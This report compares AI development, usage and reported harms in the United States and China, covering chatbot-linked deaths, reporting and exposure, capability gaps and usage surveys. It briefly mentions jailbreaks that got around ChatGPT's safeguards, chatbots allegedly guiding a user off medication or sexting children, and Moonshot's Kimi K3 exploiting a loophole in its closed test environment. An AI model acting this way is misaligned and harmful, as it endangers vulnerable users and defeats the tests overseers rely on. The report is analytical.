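# Comparing AI development and AI harms in the United States and China

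## The claim and what it takes to test it

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and people in both countries use them for work, study and companionship. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued over a series of suicides and other deaths that they blame on chatbots. No comparable series has come to light in China. Some writers treat this difference as evidence about which country regulates AI better and what AI companies owe their users.

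The Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2025) described the contrast in *The AI Suicide Problem Knows No Borders*, published in October 2025. She was prompted by a lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after his suicide. "We're not seeing a similar wave of cases in China," she wrote, and offered two explanations. Chinese developers might have made safer products or, just as likely in her view, such cases "would never see the light of day" in a country that controls its press.

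Thorbecke's evidence that Chinese chatbots might be safer came from a small test of her own. She gave DeepSeek, a popular Chinese chatbot, some of the jailbreaks (phrasings that get around a chatbot's safeguards) that Raine had reportedly used, and it kept directing her to a hotline and to other people. She called this "purely anecdotal", since Raine had talked to ChatGPT for months and long use may wear safeguards down. Her evidence that the controlled press hides such cases was circumstantial. Young Chinese people reportedly turn to chatbots for therapy and companionship. The government wants AI to spread quickly, which makes bad news about it less likely to surface. DeepSeek's own researchers had also written that open-source models, which are common in China, are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Thorbecke concluded that stories like Raine's probably happen in China and go unreported. She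 may be right, but she didn't identify an actual case, and all of her reasons would still hold if such deaths were rare.

The contrast in the column still held in February 2026, when Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that they knew of no "such highly publicized incidents" in China. The subject is publicly discussed there, however. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV's finance channel covered a Canadian woman's suit against OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (央视财经, *加拿大女子起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT设计缺陷致女儿自杀*, 2026). *我们还是理性人吗？*, by 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied the American deaths and the state laws that followed them.

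Chinese journalists also write about lesser mishaps at home. In *男子问AI选母亲下葬日；办完丧事后亲戚车祸重伤，男子决定起诉* (2026), the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) described a man who sued the company behind the chatbot Doubao because it recommended a date for his mother's burial and later called the same date unsuitable. The article also described a near-poisoning with misidentified mushrooms and a hiker whom an AI system had misdirected in the mountains. Editors in China therefore print stories about foreign deaths and minor domestic trouble, but this coverage doesn't show whether they would print one about a domestic death.

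### What a count of harms contains

An *AI harm* is an injury, loss or violation of rights to which an AI system contributed or allegedly contributed. The definition includes allegations because much of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from complaints that no court has tried. Of the two best-known American suits, one ended in a settlement in January 2026 and the other had not reached trial when 辛 and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

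An *AI incident* is a recorded event of harm or near harm in which an AI system played, or allegedly played, a part. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines the term more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) limits incidents to events that led to actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that could have led to harm a "hazard".

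If an incident monitor draws on published accounts, a country whose press prints more of them will have more recorded incidents. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats doctors' accounts of dozens of cases as harm that has already happened. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm from chatbots and concluded that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring could establish whether those reports match a real clinical pattern.

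Estimating risk from a count of harms also requires knowing the exposure and the reporting rate. *Exposure* is how many people use a kind of AI system, for how long and for what purpose. The *reporting rate* is the share of harms that become public through the press, courts, clinics or regulators. For example, NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, publishes the crashes that companies report for vehicles with automated driving features, but warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the numbers for "any measure of exposure". A company may have more crashes to report because it has more cars driving more miles. The agency adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for the owner to call.

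Harms from chatbots become public through different channels in the two countries. When an American family sues, its complaint becomes a public document the day a lawyer files it. In China, regulators may play a larger role in making harms public. Qian, in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, recounts how Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of the app Zhumengdao in June 2025 over characters that sent sexually suggestive messages to users who had said they were ten years old.

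Even assigning a harm to a country requires a rule. Bowen Wan, an engineer from Jiangsu province, lived in Seattle and died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. According to 凤凰网科技's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026), her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the 25-day schedule she followed to stop taking it. Sorting cases by the victim's origin would put her death under China. It makes more sense to sort them by where the person used the product and to record the developer's country separately. Her death then falls under the United States for both place of use and developer.

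### Five claims that people run together

The missing Chinese cases can serve as the starting point for any of these claims:

1. The harm is rarer in China.
2. The harm is as common in China, and only the reporting is lower.
3. Chinese models behave more safely than American ones.
4. Chinese law is the reason.
5. American developers could therefore have prevented the deaths in the United States.

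A comparison of chatbots' answers can easily turn into a judgment on the companies that make them. In September 2025 a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, questioned three Chinese chatbots and compared their answers with the ChatGPT messages quoted in the Raine complaint. He concluded that OpenAI and other developers, which he had not tested, "must seriously review their values and performance on user safety". The group's summary, Lingua Sinica's *Secure Engagements*, went further and said that the Chinese chatbots "consistently outperform ChatGPT", although his article describes no session with ChatGPT.

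An invented example keeps the claims apart. Suppose that in one year 50 deaths involving chatbots become public in the United States and 5 in China. Each public count is a product of three things:

public cases = users × deaths per user × reporting rate

Suppose the American figure comes from 100 million users, one death per million users, and a 50% reporting rate. The Chinese figure could come about in at least four ways.

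| Invented case | Users | Deaths per million users | Deaths | Reporting rate | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| China, fewer users | 10 million | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| China, less reporting | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| China, fewer deaths per user | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| China, a mixture | 100 million | 0.5 | 50 | 10% | 5 |

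If the only difference is that China has fewer users, the harm is rarer there in total, but each user runs the same risk as an American user, and lower reporting plays no part. If the only difference is that China has less reporting, the claim about reporting is true, and nothing suggests that Chinese models are safer. In the mixed case, the harm is half as common in China and the reporting rate is a fifth of the American one, so neither explanation is enough on its own.

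Suppose China has fewer chatbot-related deaths per user because its models are safer. Chinese law may not be the reason, since the company may have made its chatbot cautious to protect its reputation before any law required it. Or suppose the law did reduce deaths, by making every user register under a real name so that children get a restricted version. But the same measure would not have protected an American victim who was 31.

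Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that the harm is rarer requires dividing the number of cases by exposure. Showing that reporting is lower requires a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as clinical records. Testing a claim about models requires asking products from both countries the same questions, in the same language and over conversations of the same length.

China's regulations on human-like interactive AI services, the *companion rules*, cannot explain what Thorbecke saw, because they took effect on 15 July 2026, nine months after her column. Older rules might explain it. Products that one company runs under both legal systems could help test the claim about law. For example, Qian notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax offers a companion app called Xingye at home and its twin, Talkie, abroad. The claim about prevention is the most demanding, because it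 requires identifying a particular measure, available at the time, that would probably have changed the outcome of a particular case.

### The developers and the regulators

The main American developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Character.AI is the best-known American maker of *companion chatbots*, which offer sustained emotional interaction, often through a character with a personality. In China, ByteDance makes Doubao, Alibaba makes Qwen and Baidu makes Ernie. Younger Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and adapt them for free, while most of the top American models are available only as a paid service, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. American companies already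 build on Chinese models, so harm can occur in a different country from the one where the model was trained.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and AI services in China. It works mainly by *prior control*, which means setting rules that a service must meet before or while it operates, such as filing and safety testing requirements.

The United States has no single counterpart. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children the same year, and courts decide what companies owe to people who have been harmed. Singer and Sheehan describe the difference as central oversight in China versus liability and the threat of lawsuits in the American states. That description fits California better than New York, because California lets injured users sue under its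 companion law, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, as 辛 and colleagues point out.

### The same comparison in the other direction

People associate harms such as suicides linked to chatbots with the United States, and political censorship with China. A China Media Project article praised Chinese chatbots for their handling of a crisis, but also accused Chinese developers of "straightjacketing their models" to suit the state's political goals.

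All five claims can also be tested with the countries exchanged. Political distortion may be rarer in American models, or researchers may have looked for it less. The claim about law has stronger initial support here, because China's regulation of generative AI requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and the CAC's standards body has set out how to test a model's output for illegal content. But a stronger claim about law weakens the case against the individual developer, who cannot lawfully do otherwise. By contrast, if a legal requirement prevents chatbot deaths in China, American developers look worse for not having adopted it voluntarily.

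Officials also differ over which harms to worry about. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that when China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about the dangers of AI in September 2026, he put deepfakes, influence operations and the loss of social stability first and did not mention human extinction.

A country may lack a particular AI harm because the technology that could cause it has not arrived there. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. If Xu is right, China has had fewer incidents with autonomous AI systems mainly because it has had less exposure to highly capable ones, not because it has been more careful. That lower exposure may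 not last. Thorbecke also cites an American security company's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment during a cybersecurity test.

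## Comparing where AI is researched and built

Whether Eric Xu is right depends on how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. China is ahead on several measures of AI development. Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The Next Web (2026) reported the survey's investment figure.

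| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of later citations to AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Data centers, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 |
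| Private AI investment, as a ratio | 23 | 1 |

### Papers, patents and researchers

Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, and 39% of those from 2024 have no known country. If those papers were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%. The list of the 100 most-cited papers is a better guide to influence. On that list, the United States led China by 64 papers to 33 in 2021 and by 46 to 41 in 2024. Papers with authors from both countries count for both.

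Paper counts leave out research that companies do not publish. Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025 but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems, so paper counts probably understate American research more than Chinese research.

China has also gained ground in research on responsible AI, which includes alignment, bias and interpretability. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, the United States led in 2024 with 788 accepted papers to China's 322, but China overtook it in 2025. These papers don't show whether any company applied the findings to its chatbots.

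Patents show what inventors thought was worth protecting, but countries set different standards for granting them. China granted about six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024, or one and a half times as many per person. Later inventors build on Chinese patents less often. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are a flawed measure too, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

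The survey's data supplier identified 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 but does not cover China, so the survey has no comparable figure for researchers there. The survey shows that the net inflow of such authors and inventors to the United States fell by more than 90% between 2022 and 2025, but not how many of those who stayed away chose China.

### Notable models

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. People still often quote its 2024 count of 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones. A Fudan University summary of the AI Index gives 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2023. The count for 2025 is 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

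These figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different editions of the survey and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. They suggest that American output grew in 2025 and Chinese output doubled, but Stanford HAI found, using the newer data, that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. The revised counts for 2024 must therefore be higher than 50 and 30.

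A count of models also gives a research system that few people try the same weight as a chatbot with a mass audience, so it is of little use for estimating exposure.

### Computing power and investment

The data center figures show only that the United States has many more buildings, not how large they are or how much of each serves AI. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip), but breaks that total down by chip designer, not by country.

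Individual models can be compared more closely by the computation used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. It labels both estimates speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used less than 1% of Grok 4's computation by the same estimates, yet scored 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 147 for Grok 4. Four months of progress in training methods may partly explain this, but computing power is clearly a poor measure of capability. It still matters because a company with more chips can serve more users at once.

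The American lead in private AI investment is growing. American private investment was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, according to *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025), which took the figure from the previous edition of the AI Index. But private investment figures exclude state money, which matters more in China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

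### The gap between the best models

The smallest estimates of the gap come from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. That 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. Many reports convert the lead into a gap of 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave "around 3 percent". These percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink them without changing any votes.

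The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models on tasks with checkable answers. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI looks for the values that best fit all the results under this rule:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rated models' abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, then about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

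DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of about two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's partly because of the choice of tasks. The two models scored 97% and 100% on one set of high-school mathematics problems, which were too easy to reveal much of a gap. They scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, which is a reason to favor CAISI's figure. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

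Most other estimates fall between those two figures, and one is lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model from June with an American one from the previous December. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an article by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, dated Moonshot's Kimi K3 against two indexes. Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch AI's index uses a method close to CAISI's, but the analyst had to calculate a preliminary score for Kimi K3.

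| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best at each date | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch AI index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

All of these measure how long ago American models performed as well as the Chinese model does now. Forecasts of how long China will need to match today's best American model can give a longer gap. The analyst estimated that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would need almost nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month.

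News reports from autumn 2026 differ on whether China is catching up with the United States. In September, the Associated Press described China as closing the gap in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most of the evidence based on broad sets of tasks is consistent with a lag of roughly four to nine months.

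The lag partly supports Xu's explanation for harms that require highly capable models. The British and American testing institutes had models attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so China's best models are no longer too weak to pose this kind of risk.

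The explanation doesn't hold for chatbot deaths. Adam Raine was using GPT-4o, and Epoch AI scores the November 2024 version of that model at 130. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, scores 139. China has had chatbots at least that capable for almost two years.

### Strategies, chips and general intelligence

Chinese companies compete on price as well as on open weights. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative.

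The division between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights.

The two governments' plans also differ in emphasis. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race to win and calls for more data centers and exports, though it also encourages open-weight models. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets targets for use, with AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Industry is a large part of the plan, and Rogelberg (2026) notes that China still installs more industrial robots than any other country.

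The House Homeland Security Committee regards open-weight release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Companies also have a simpler commercial motive, because one with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let others supply the computing power.

Chips are scarce in China partly because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to the country since October 2022. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and Huawei's chips account for only a small share of the world's supply. Chinese companies have still built very large models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model.

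It is hard to say how much the controls contribute to the lag, because two other factors also affect it. American companies have far more private money, which would put them ahead even if chips were freely available. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, helps Chinese companies catch up. The House committee says that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The analyst scaling01 accepts that distillation happens but considers its extent unknown, and points out that following a leader is easier than being first.

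People also disagree about whether Chinese developers are aiming for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Skeptics point to state plans, which concentrate on factories, services and public administration. Others note that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's goal too.

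Both can be true, since the state's plans don't bind a company's research team to the same aims. Statements to investors are weak evidence of a company's aims, because a grand goal attracts money and staff. The models that companies build are better evidence, and one as large and general as Kimi K3 would be an odd choice for a developer interested only in factory software. If the leading Chinese developers do want AGI, a low number of incidents with autonomous systems may only mean that those developers are some months behind.

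### Where development sits inside each country

AI development in both countries is concentrated in a few cities. Four companies headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) account for 41 of the 50 notable US models in 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both from Hangzhou, account for 15 of China's 30. Most of the other leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Baidu and ByteDance, are in Beijing.

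Li and Yin scored seven Chinese regions on a scale of 0 to 100. East China (including Shanghai and Hangzhou) scored 40.0, North China (including Beijing) 35.9, and South China (including Guangdong) 28.4. The other four scored between 8.6 and 10.8, although Li and Yin see new centers forming in inland cities such as Chengdu and Xi'an. All seven scores are below China's national score of 59.4, so the national score can't be an average of the regional ones. The regional scores are useful for ranking regions within China, but not for comparing Shanghai with the United States.

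People can use an AI app far from where it was developed. A teenager in Gansu can open the same app as one in Beijing, so the location of AI development doesn't indicate where harm will occur.

### How weights decide a composite index

Li and Yin's national scores, 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China, combine seven dimensions. For each indicator, they fixed a low and a high value in advance and placed each country between the two. They then multiplied each dimension's score by a weight and added the results. Dividing a dimension's published points by its weight gives its score out of 100.

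| Dimension | Weight | US points | China points | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 9.98 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.03 | 8.72 | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.15 | 6.91 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
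| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | 41.0 | 70.0 |

With equal weights the result hardly changes, and the United States leads by 68.3 to 60.6. Someone worried about the most powerful systems might give half the weight to technical performance and divide the rest among the other six dimensions in their published proportions, which would increase the American lead from about 9 points to 13. Someone interested in how far AI has entered daily life might give social impact 40%, and China would lead by 62.9 to 59.1. The two countries tie when social impact gets about 31% of the weight.

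The choice of low and high values also matters, and the paper doesn't list them. Li and Yin acknowledge that their index doesn't fully capture the 2024 surge in general-purpose models, so it is a weak guide to the present.

The policy score is the most likely to mislead in a debate about harm. The United States gets 89 and China 53, partly because American federal and state lawmakers have become much more active on AI. Without the policy score, the American lead in the index falls to less than 6 points. A writer who believes that China's stricter rules keep its users safer would give China the higher policy score, so citing the index's total would mean accepting a judgment that contradicts their argument.

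## Comparing who uses AI and for what

Estimating risk from a count of harms requires data on exposure, starting with the number of users. The United States has about 130 million adult chatbot users, and China has more than 600 million users of generative AI. If chatbots contributed to the same number of deaths in both countries, the death rate per user would be more than four times as high in the United States.

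China has several times as many users as the United States, so a lack of users can't explain why no series of deaths has come to light there. But people in China may have fewer of the long, personal conversations that preceded some of the American deaths.

### Who counts as a user

China's official internet survey, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)'s *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), put the number of generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. CNNIC's figure for the end of June 2026 is more than 700 million, or over 50% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The newer figure is a calculated estimate, according to 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

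The best American figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. In February 2026, 49% of them said they used chatbots.

The two percentages measure different things, although they are almost equal. CNNIC counts anyone aged six or older who has used a generative AI product in the past six months. Pew asked adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. About 26% of Chinese users are 19 or younger. Without them, the December figure falls to 443 million, or about 40% of the roughly 1.1 billion people in China aged 20 or over. On that basis, American adults are somewhat more likely to use AI, though China still has more than three times as many adult users.

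The surveys also cover different products. CNNIC includes image generators and built-in phone assistants. Pew's chatbot question leaves out the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of American adults read. If reading a summary counted as using generative AI, the American figure would be at least 60%.

Microsoft uses one definition to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in many countries. It bases its estimates on data that Windows devices send back, and adjusts for other devices. For the first half of 2025, it estimated 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) reports an official Chinese count of 36.5% of the whole population for June 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion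 Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the American share at 31.3% by early 2026, still well below Pew's 49%.

Microsoft's method is poorly suited to measuring AI use in China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of the country and that the indicator includes only selected websites and apps. CNNIC found that 86% of Chinese users use AI through apps and 34% through a website. But CNNIC is a state body, and the government has set targets for AI use, so an independent check on CNNIC's numbers is useful.

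TechNode (2026) reported that the research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps (apps built around AI) in May 2026, up 85.4% from a year earlier. That implies about 269 million in May 2025. CNNIC's figure for the following month was 515 million, while Microsoft's percentage works out at about 150 million. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since QuestMobile counts monthly use and leaves out phone assistants. Depending on which user count is chosen, the same number of Chinese harm cases in mid-2025 could produce per-user rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

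| Estimate | Who counts as a user | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Adults who say they ever use a chatbot | 49% | No figure |
| CNNIC, December 2025 | Anyone who used generative AI in the past six months | No figure | 42.8% |
| THE Journal, first half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64, from Microsoft's device data | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| TechNode, May 2026 | People who use an AI-native app in a month | No figure | 499 million |

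Surveys within one country can also give different results. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly, while in Pew's survey 34% of adults used them several times a week or more. China has more users than the United States by every estimate here, but none is precise enough to show whether risk per user differs slightly between the two countries.

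### The main products and the time people spend on them

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in the United States, where 44% of adults use it. Google's Gemini follows with 24%, Microsoft's Copilot with 17% and Meta AI with 14%. Character.AI reaches 3%, or about 8 million adults. The survey behind these figures doesn't cover minors, so it understates the audience of any product popular with teenagers.

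The companies' own totals are larger, but harder to use for a national comparison because they cover users worldwide. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google claims more than 750 million active users of Gemini.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in mainland China. Some people get around the restrictions, but most use domestic products. China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025) cites a survey in which more than 90% of users named domestic models as their first choice. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the required filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

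ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million. These add up to 679 million, well above QuestMobile's total of 499 million, because many people use more than one app, so adding up the users of separate products would overstate how many people face a risk.

The ranking changes if one counts how often people open each app instead of how many people use it. In September 2026 the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times and the average DeepSeek user 66 times, according to QuestMobile's autumn report. Tencent's Yuanbao averaged 39 and Qwen fewer than 20. If user numbers had changed little since May, people opened DeepSeek more than twice as many times in total as Qwen, although Qwen had more users.

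Time spent varies even more between types of product. In December 2025, people spent an average of 143 minutes a month on AI-native apps but only 6 minutes on phone manufacturers' assistants. About 41% of Chinese users use these assistants. In CNNIC's headline number, someone who asks a phone for the weather counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

By May 2026, the average time spent on AI-native apps had reached 183 minutes per user a month, or about six minutes a day. All users together spent about 1.5 billion hours a month on them. The average doesn't show how many people spend hours talking to a chatbot, and those people matter most for a harm like dependence.

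Pew measured how often Americans use chatbots instead of how many minutes they spend on them. Among American chatbot users, 8% said they used one "almost constantly" and another 25% several times a day, while 31% used one less than several times a week. These figures don't show whether Americans spend more time with chatbots than people in China do, because ten quick questions may take less time than one long conversation.

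### What people use chatbots for

Both surveys asked users about their purposes, and some of the categories are close enough to compare.

| Purpose | American users, February 2026 | Chinese users, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information or answering questions | 86% | 76.0% |
| Creating or editing images and videos | 48% | 47.8% |
| Entertainment | 51% | 30.1% |
| Work | 63% of those with jobs | 32.5% (summaries, minutes and slides) |
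| Medical advice | 42% | No figure |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | No figure |
| Companionship | 8% | No figure |

CNNIC's published categories of AI use don't include emotional use, so the Chinese figures most relevant to chatbot deaths are missing. A user who asks Doubao how to get over a divorce is probably counted under "answering questions". Yet the same CNNIC report praises companion robots for combining AI with human emotion and creating new opportunities for "emotional consumption" (情感消费).

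About 27 million American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. If Chinese users aged 20 or over did so at the American rate, there would be almost 90 million of them. At a quarter of that rate, there would be about 22 million, fewer than in the United States. So although China has far more chatbot users overall, fewer people there may use chatbots for emotional support or advice, which could explain part of the difference in deaths.

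Counting only the users of companion apps such as Character.AI or Xingye would not fill the gap, because it would miss people who come to ChatGPT or Doubao for practical tasks and later use them for personal matters. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei told Mills Rodrigo that people who use a chatbot for everything else naturally start asking it for personal advice. In interviews with nine people who had gone through delusional spirals with chatbots, more than half had first used them for practical tasks.

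### AI Plus and use at work

In China, AI also reaches people who do not use chatbots, partly through the government's AI Plus programme. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the overall aims, ministries write plans for their sectors, and local governments and companies carry them out. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

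Five government bodies have called for local clinics to widely use AI to help with diagnosis by 2027. In government offices, AI systems already handle nearly a third of the enquiries that would otherwise go to staff, according to CNNIC. Patients and benefits claimants may therefore be exposed to an AI system's mistakes without choosing to use it, and a survey of chatbot users would not count these people.

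Estimates of business adoption in China vary widely. CNNIC cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which the share of industrial companies using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Yet 人民日报's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) puts AI use among larger manufacturers at just over 30% in June 2026. The two figures probably cover different groups of companies or use different thresholds for adoption, since factories are unlikely to have given up AI during a national campaign to spread it.

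Pew found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work. A share of workers is usually a better guide to how many people AI affects than a share of companies, because a company where one engineer uses an AI model may count as an adopter. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) gives the nearest Chinese figure, 193 million monthly users of AI office tools in October 2026, up 84.4% since July. That equals about a quarter of China's workforce, but some of those users may be students, and Pew's question also covers general chatbots that people use at work.

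China's lead in industrial robots is a poor guide to people's exposure to AI, because many of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI. More than 140 Chinese companies make humanoid robots and have launched over 330 models, but these numbers don't show how many of the robots work near people.

The clearest Chinese figure on driverless taxis comes from Baidu, whose Apollo Go service had completed more than 17 million rides by November 2025. Brookings notes that the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as world leaders in autonomous driving, but the company with the best technology has not necessarily driven the most miles. Apollo Go also operates abroad, and its total is not broken down by country, so it measures the use of a Chinese company's taxis rather than the use of driverless taxis in China.

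### Chinese AI and AI in China

The distinction between the developer's country and the user's country also applies to chatbots. A table can show the two separately, with one on each axis.

| | Used in the United States | Used in China |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer** | ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use | Claude, which three Chinese AI companies queried on a large scale to train their own models, according to Anthropic |
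| **Chinese developer** | Alibaba's Qwen, which runs inside Airbnb's customer service agent; MiniMax's companion app Talkie | Doubao, with 382 million monthly users |

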